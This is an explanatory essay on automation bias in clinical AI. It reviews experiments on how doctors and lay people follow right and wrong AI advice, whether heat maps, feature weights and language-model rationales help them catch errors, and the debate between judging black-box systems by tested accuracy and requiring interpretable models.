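Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Most experiments with doctors concern commission, probably because it is easier to study. A researcher can plant a wrong suggestion and count how many people accept it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the patient's next steps. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

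| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall accuracy on the 40 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column applies each group's two averages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. On these figures, the less experienced groups did worse than that, and the veterans, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, barely did better. The radiologists rejected a fair number of right suggestions and often failed to correct wrong ones. Their reliance was badly calibrated in both directions, so "blind trust" is not a good description of what went wrong.

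The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% is weak evidence about real hospitals. The researchers simulated the AI, with far more errors than a clinic would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of only five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included none made without a suggestion, so there is no way to tell how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have got wrong alone.

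*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a small experiment in which nine readers looked at brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. In some scans, the software marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to have fully protected them in this experiment, though 30 readings is a small sample.

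Advice in fluent prose might be more persuasive than a category or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

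Doctors offered unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the effect on those cases would be about 28 points if the others were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the advice was optional and that about 70% of the doctors did so.

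The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. No group worked without the model, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Real software and a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system with its natural errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

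With the program's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched sides to agree with the program. These switches corrected 29 errors but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones.

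Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the program was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the experts must have given in to bad advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. However, nobody repeated the task without the program, so some of the 38 changes could be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 24% one week may well estimate 27% two weeks later without help.

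Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. They were larger, though, with an average error of 27.8 points against 19.4. To see why, the researchers treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

F = (1 − w)I + wA

Here, I is the expert's first estimate, A is the program's estimate, and F is the expert's final estimate. If an expert first thinks 20%, the program shows 40%, and she settles on 30%, then w is 0.5. When the researchers fitted a separate weight to each estimate, the program's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

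As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, a weight near one half is roughly what a rational person would give to a well-meaning, independent adviser, and people usually give other people's advice only about 30%. The problem is that the experts also moved towards the program's bad estimates, though less than towards the good ones, so they could partly tell the difference. Experts with more experience moved less.

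### Missing what the system missed

Doctors can disagree with a wrong suggestion because it appears on the screen, but when software misses a cancer, they see only an unmarked image, as they would for a healthy patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the software had missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the software. The researchers deliberately filled the test with errors and studied only ten readers, but their experiment provides the comparison that the mammography study lacked.

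Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear, but they haven't tested the idea. They point out that hospitals might not notice the problem, because the incident report will record that a doctor missed a tumour, with no sign that the software played any part. They also argue that safeguards against bad advice can't help here because there is no advice to question, but this goes too far. A department could have its doctors write down their own opinion of every scan before seeing any output, flagged or not. This would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save, but it could still help.

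A doctor can catch what the software misses only if she is still good at finding it herself. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

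Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that constant AI support can weaken unaided performance. That may be true, but mainly because there is so little other evidence. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, and once the software was in use, the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. A fall over three months could mean either that the doctors lost a skill or that they got used to waiting for a prompt. Getting used to a prompt would be easier to reverse, and the ten minutes of manual control in the flight simulator give some reason to hope for that.

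### Ignored alarms and lost trust

Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is usually caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a dangerous infection, and an alarm goes off for 90% of them and for 10% of everyone else. It will go off for 9 of the 10 infected patients and 99 of the 990 others. A nurse who answers all 108 alarms will find 9 infections and learn that most alarms are false.

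Sánchez cites an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model in which about 88% of the alerts were false. Raising the alert threshold would reduce interruptions but make the model miss more cases, and no threshold avoids both problems unless the model improves.

Lee and See note that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. They also describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowdown, making people more careful. The Therac-25's operators had heard the opposite sort of rumour, that the machine could hardly hurt anyone.

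Lee and See's review contains mixed evidence on whether people abandon a machine after seeing it make one mistake. Trust usually falls after a single fault and then gradually recovers. But people who expect perfection may stop using a system when they find that it isn't perfect, and its worst behaviour affects their trust more than its ordinary successes. A bad start seems to do lasting damage. Once people have gone back to doing the job by hand, they no longer see the machine working, so they may not notice that it has improved.

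Disuse is harder to see than misuse because nobody investigates the accident that a neglected system would have prevented. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare measurement. Fifty doctors worked on difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference tools. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it left most of its advantage unused. They may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression or just asked it poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

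Given this result and the Pakistani trial, it is hard to say that doctors simply trust language models too much or too little. A general warning to be sceptical might have helped the doctors who received planted errors but hurt those in Goh's trial.

### Is it the opacity?

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opacity makes automation bias worse. According to the paper, a doctor who can't examine the basis for a recommendation must either follow it blindly or reject it completely. This is plausible, but the paper illustrates it with an invented case of a missed infection, and the experiments above don't test it. To test it, researchers would have to give some people an opaque system and others the same system with its workings visible.

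The displays in the mammography and pathology studies were only partly opaque. The radiologists could see a heatmap laid over the image, as the screenshots with RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. The pathology experts saw the cells that the program had detected, along with example images meant to explain its estimate. Both groups still followed bad advice. Studies that add or remove explanations could test whether they would have followed more of it without these aids.

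There is also some evidence that this reliance isn't specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice about something you aren't sure of yourself. Human experts are also black boxes in a sense, although you can ask them what they meant.

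Surveys of trust won't answer this question either. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people about it. Relatively few of the 140 looked at whether people trusted the system when trust was warranted.

The older research on factory automation suggests that people can cope with a surprising amount of error if they know when to expect it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people would keep using faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Seeing inside a system is one way to learn where it fails, but there may be easier ones. Rosbach and colleagues trained their program on one collection of breast cancer images, tested it partly on images from two others, and attribute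 its errors to the differences between the collections. A pathologist who knew which collection an image came from would have had a useful hint about when to doubt the program, even without understanding how it worked.

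## Do explanations help people catch the system's errors?

Experiments that add or remove explanations have mostly had disappointing results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that explanations make people more likely to follow a system's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. This is disappointing because, if opacity causes misplaced reliance, showing people a system's reasons should reduce it. For example, a doctor who can see why a program calls a mole cancerous ought to notice when the reason is a bad one.

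### What an explanation can look like

For medical images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. For a patient's record, it is more often a list of feature weights, which shows how much each fact about the patient counted. A popular method called SHAP divides up the difference between this patient's score and the average score:

score = average score + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

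If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 25%, SHAP might assign 9 percentage points to her age, 8 to her blood sugar and −2 to her weight. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model that approximates the black box for inputs similar to hers. Other systems show similar cases, such as photos of moles with the same diagnosis, or have a language model write a rationale.

These are all post-hoc explanations. An additional method produces them after the system has its answer, so they may not match how the system got there. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a team that trained three neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and applied LIME to each. The regions LIME marked as important overlapped only partly across the networks. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have gotten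 some of them wrong, and a doctor looking at the pictures couldn't tell which.

The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a machine-learning algorithm built from Florida court data. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if he or she is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
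- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A faithful explanation reflects the process that actually produced the output. If this model predicts an arrest for a black man of 40 with five earlier offences, the faithful explanation is that he has more than three. An analyst who can see only the model's outputs might notice that it flags 80% of black defendants and 20% of white ones. The rule "predict an arrest if the defendant is black" would then match the model 80% of the time, and it would attribute this man's result to his race. But the model doesn't use race as an input, so its prediction would reverse if he had one earlier offence instead of five, but not if he were white.

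Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS included race, but COMPAS itself may not. (Because criminal history is correlated with race, COMPAS could still treat black defendants worse without using it, so an unfaithful explanation can point to a real problem.)

Rudin argues convincingly that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. A simplified explanation can still be exactly right about one patient and wrong about the next, but the doctor doesn't know whether it is right about the patient she is treating.

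Heat maps often contain too little information to be either right or wrong. Rudin shows two for the same photo of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost the same. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which such methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models. Heat maps can also mark the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

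### Moles, rashes and fluent prose

Nature Medicine published a detailed test of four of these formats in August 2026. The numbers here come from the preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical training each looked at 12 photos of moles and judged whether each mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. The researchers chose the photos so the AI program was right about ten of the 12.

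Some participants saw only the program's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written rationale. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, generated the rationales to support diagnoses that a different model had made.

With AI, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format.

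| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, and the written rationale had the largest effect on both. If people had used the rationales to catch errors, the losses in the third column would have shrunk. The evidence for the extra harm is fairly weak, though. After statistical adjustment, people lost 4.8 points more with the rationales than with the bare prediction when the program was wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

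Participants were still more accurate overall with written rationales than with predictions alone, because the program was usually right. If the gains and losses in the table held for a less accurate program, rationales would improve overall accuracy whenever the program was right more than about 58% of the time. Participants would have been even more accurate, at 83%, if they had copied the program every time. So an explanation that only persuades can be useful when the system is much more accurate than its user.

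Hildt describes a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. Its alerts came without explanations and didn't significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. Explanations might have helped here by persuading dispatchers to act on the alerts, and Hildt thinks their absence may have contributed to the result. The program's many false alarms may also have contributed, and nobody has tested which mattered more.

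The quality of a rationale seemed to matter little, which should worry designers. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they supported a diagnosis. When the system's prediction was correct but its explanation was rated low, people did 11.7 points better with written rationales than with heat maps. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

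The mistaken rationales rarely contained invented details. For one harmless but unusual mole that the program had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and somebody looking for it in an irregular mole will probably find some. The participants' confidence was also a poorer guide to their accuracy when they saw rationales for incorrect predictions.

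### Were the doctors really immune?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task, typing in up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photos of skin disease. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Using a program that was right about 79% of the time raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

The doctors' accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the prediction and a written rationale, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from being misled.

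That conclusion may be too generous. Doctors who get 11.5% of cases right have very little accuracy to lose. A doctor who couldn't identify a rash and copied the program's wrong suggestion would only have replaced one wrong answer with another, leaving her score unchanged. The lay people had only two options, so their accuracy fell every time they abandoned a correct answer because of the program.

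The researchers tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the doctors' task. The students were more likely than the doctors to be what the study calls "deferential", meaning that they got nothing right when the program was wrong. But on an open-ended task, this label also includes people who reached a wrong diagnosis on their own. The doctors' greater knowledge of skin may therefore explain some of the difference.

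The doctors' confidence did track their accuracy much better with a written rationale (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague, so a rationale could be useful in a clinic even if it doesn't improve her first answer.

The study also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's output from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. The two groups were about equally accurate in the end, but more of those who saw the AI first were deferential. The share was higher by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors given written rationales. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the doctors' weak point. That is plausible, since a doctor who has already committed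 to an answer can compare the rationale with it. But the 153 doctors were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only three or four people.

Everyone in both experiments worked from photos alone, with no medical history. Xu and colleagues also note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious rationale might have misled fewer people.

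### Twenty cases for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

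| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

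The last column doesn't support that very well. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often as those who got hardly any explanation. They also didn't seem to check the reasoning, because they accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Each figure for wrong advice rests on only a few cases, since GPT-4 made four mistakes in the step-by-step format and five in the plain one.

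Part of the gain arose because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate, so those radiologists received better advice. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this accuracy difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

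The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't fix on the first one. When the top suggestion was wrong, they usually accepted it, even though the right answer was sometimes further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

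### When the explanation gave the error away

All these rationales made the best case for whatever answer the system had produced. An earlier trial tested whether an explanation that exposed a bad reason would work better. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

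Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, some of which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. Those heat maps showed what was wrong with the model, so a clinician who understood them would have had a strong reason to ignore the prediction.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. The ordinary models raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The difference of about two points between the biased models with and without heat maps could easily be chance, though the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 7 points.

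Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means. A coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age. The clinician sees a patch on the chest X-ray of a patient with a chest problem, and it looks reasonable.

Heat maps have done little for specialists either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. Explanations do reliably increase people's trust in a system. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports this effect, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

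Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photos with technical specifications. Some participants could also see separate assessments, one based on the photos and one on the specifications. They followed the combined advice more when the two assessments agreed, but disagreement did not change how much they followed it. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right.

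The participants were reassured when the two sources agreed but ignored the warning when they disagreed. It seems harsh to blame them, because two sources that agree are usually more reliable, and ignoring the disagreements did them no harm here. But the pattern suggests that a more transparent display may not make people suspicious at the right moments.

### Three views of what to do

Rudin argues for building readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age and income. Her three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data. She proposes that nobody should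 deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and says this would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all high-stakes decisions.

The earlier experiments don't count against her, since they tested heat maps and rationales, which she wants to replace. But readable models haven't clearly made people better at catching individual errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that studies comparing readable models with post-hoc explanations found no significant difference in how well people decided. This isn't surprising, since a judge can read all three rules and still not know whether the defendant will be arrested again.

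Readable models help more with a different kind of mistake. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge could easily see the same omission in the three-rule model and take the crime into account herself. Typing errors are also easier to catch. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

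Rudin's argument is a strong case against selling courts a secret score when three rules are enough. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants software to read scans. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior researcher on the dermatology study, had already doubted post-hoc explanations in a 2021 paper with two colleagues. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and the two colleagues argued that explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour but not for deciding about a single patient, because users can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

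The later experiments mostly support this. The lay people in the dermatology study couldn't tell good rationales from bad, and the clinicians in Jabbour's trial missed a clue on their screens. The claim about general behaviour also seems right. Rudin mentions a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment. One heat map with a bright spot in the corner means little to a busy doctor, but a developer who sees the same spot on hundreds of images will investigate.

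Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. Highlighting part of a scan doesn't show which feature there affected the program's output, but "blood sugar" refers to the same measurement in the program as it does for the doctor. The evidence for this argument is weak, although the reasoning sounds sensible. Fok and Weld list many experiments with feature weights for loans, income, reoffending and sepsis treatment. People given explanations did not do better than both the unaided person and the AI alone in any of them.

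Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations without claiming that they are faithful. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. False models can also aid understanding, as simplified models do in science. The comparison with experts is fair, but it only partly supports their defence, because a colleague has usually earned some trust over the years and a doctor can ask her follow-up questions.

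Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The heat maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, consistent with the original theory. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. However, Fok and Weld include Wang and Yin's experiments among those where explanations didn't help people outperform both the AI and an unaided human. People can evidently learn something about how a model behaves without getting much better at recognizing its errors.

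### Checking and persuading

Fok and Weld have a theory that would explain why heat maps worked for lung lesions but failed for respiratory failure. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the particular output in front of her.

In their example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user can either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can trace it and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science likewise have solutions that take a long time to find but are quick to check.

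The path would be good even if the system had guessed it. On this view, faithfulness, which is central to Rudin's criticism, is largely irrelevant to an operator making a single decision, although it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to fix the model.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people working with the AI did that well without explanations too. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had succeeded. Researchers could test the theory properly by classifying the explanations before running the experiments.

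It does help explain the later experiments. A heat map for a lung lesion shows the radiologist where to check for one. A heat map for pneumonia or heart failure marks an area she would examine anyway and gives her no new way to decide between the two. The husky and flute maps can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they look the same for both.

Whether readers can check an explanation also depends on their expertise. A dermatologist can verify "irregular border" because she knows how irregular a harmless border can be. A worried person with a phone can see that the border isn't a perfect circle and will probably take this as confirmation. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for less experienced users, the explanation itself may become part of the evidence. That evidence is weak if a language model could have written an equally good explanation for the opposite diagnosis.

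Even in the maze example, a system that reports no way through has no path to draw, so the user must again either trust it or search for herself. Software that finds no tumour on a scan also has nothing to highlight, so this kind of explanation would have done little to help the breast-screening readers who overlooked the cancers their software had missed.

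## If a system passes its tests, does it matter that nobody can see inside?

If explanations rarely help people catch a system's errors, a hospital could stop asking for them and judge the system only by how often it is right. Several philosophers and doctors defend this position, and it has considerable merit.

### The case for accuracy

The best-known defence is *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions*, by the philosopher Alex John London (2019). London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have treated mood disorders with lithium for decades, though researchers still can't explain why it helps. Doctors prescribe these drugs because patients who take them do better. London thinks they should judge a diagnostic program the same way, by its proven accuracy.

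Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor has good reason to believe a program's output if the process behind it reliably gives true results, whether or not she can follow the steps. An MRI scanner is a black box to most doctors who use it, and nobody thinks they should ignore its images. Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy diagnosis doesn't by itself justify acting on it, because ethical questions remain.

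Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the Validation View as the position that a doctor is justified in using a device's output if the device has passed the kind of evaluation that drugs and medical devices go through. The rival Explanation View holds that the doctor also needs to know why the device produced that output. Ghassemi and her colleagues, who doubted that explanations help with individual patients, take the Validation View. They want rigorous testing in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients end up healthier.

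Refusing to use an accurate system also has a downside. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in Science, of MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard simulated cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), all 304 of these cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine. The physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

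With 304 cases, the margin of error on the 83% is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. If the result carried over to a hospital, rejecting the system for being opaque would mean 47 more wrong diagnoses per 100 such patients.

The advantage Microsoft's system showed over physicians in testing might not carry over to practice. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized an earlier version of the study, in which 21 physicians scored 20% without access to textbooks or colleagues. Allowing references in the new study closed about a quarter of the gap, but Microsoft still compared its system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and no real patients took part. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel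 Deaconess Medical Center, so the advantage probably doesn't depend entirely on simulation.

A system chosen for its accuracy may also be partly transparent. A doctor working with MAI-DxO could see which tests it ordered and what they showed, and could compare the diagnosis with those results, even without knowing how the system reached it.

All these arguments hold only if somebody has shown that the system is accurate. What external testing can show depends on how the system works inside and how rare its failures have to be.

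### A box that fails on the 256th input

Suppose a sealed box doubles any number typed into it. Inside, a one-byte counter goes up by 1 with each input and returns to zero after 255, like the counter behind the second Yakima overdose. The box gives a wrong answer whenever the counter returns to zero. If the counter starts at zero, the box gives 255 right answers and then a wrong one, whatever the numbers are.

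A tester enters 200 numbers a day and switches the box off every evening, which resets the counter. She could do this for a million days and record 200 million right answers. An operator who leaves the box switched on will get a wrong answer on the 256th input.

The tester could try every possible number and still not find the fault, because the fault depends on the box's internal state, meaning whatever the box has stored from earlier inputs. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, a different machine would have given exactly the same results. Testers can do better if they know the maximum number of internal states. A run of 256 inputs is enough to expose a one-byte counter. But a four-byte counter has about 4.3 billion states, and at ten inputs a second the tester would wait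 more than 13 years for the first wrong answer.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explain that a design flaw can produce a wrong output at once, or it can corrupt the internal state and spoil some later output. They were writing in 1993 about systems such as flight controls, which run continuously and carry information forward from one moment to the next.

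Some AI systems are easier to test in this respect. A program that reads scans and stores nothing between them has no counter to overflow. But an AI agent that keeps notes and files from earlier tasks has a very large hidden state, so a hundred good performances, each from a fresh start, may be weak evidence of how it will perform on its hundredth task in a row.

### What a clean record proves

Now suppose that hidden state isn't a problem. The trials are independent, and the system has the same unknown probability p of failing in each one. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is

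(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is high, a long run without failures would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually set the limit at luck of one in 20, so they look for the value of p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. A system that has passed 300 trials could still fail about once in every 100 uses. (The 95% describes the method. If many testers used it on many systems, the true failure rate would be above the calculated limit in at most 5% of cases.)

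The clinic in Tyler had treated about 500 patients on its Therac-25 before its first accident. By the statistical rule of three (3/500), that record couldn't rule out an injury rate as high as one in 167. The real rate was probably lower. If it was one in 1,000, as Saltzer's guess of six injuries among several thousand patients roughly suggests, a clinic had a 61% chance of treating 500 people without an accident.

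The Therac-25's maker cited 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the failure rate could still have been as high as one in about 900 hours. To support its fault tree's figure of one in 250 million by trials alone, the company would have needed about 750 million trials without a failure.

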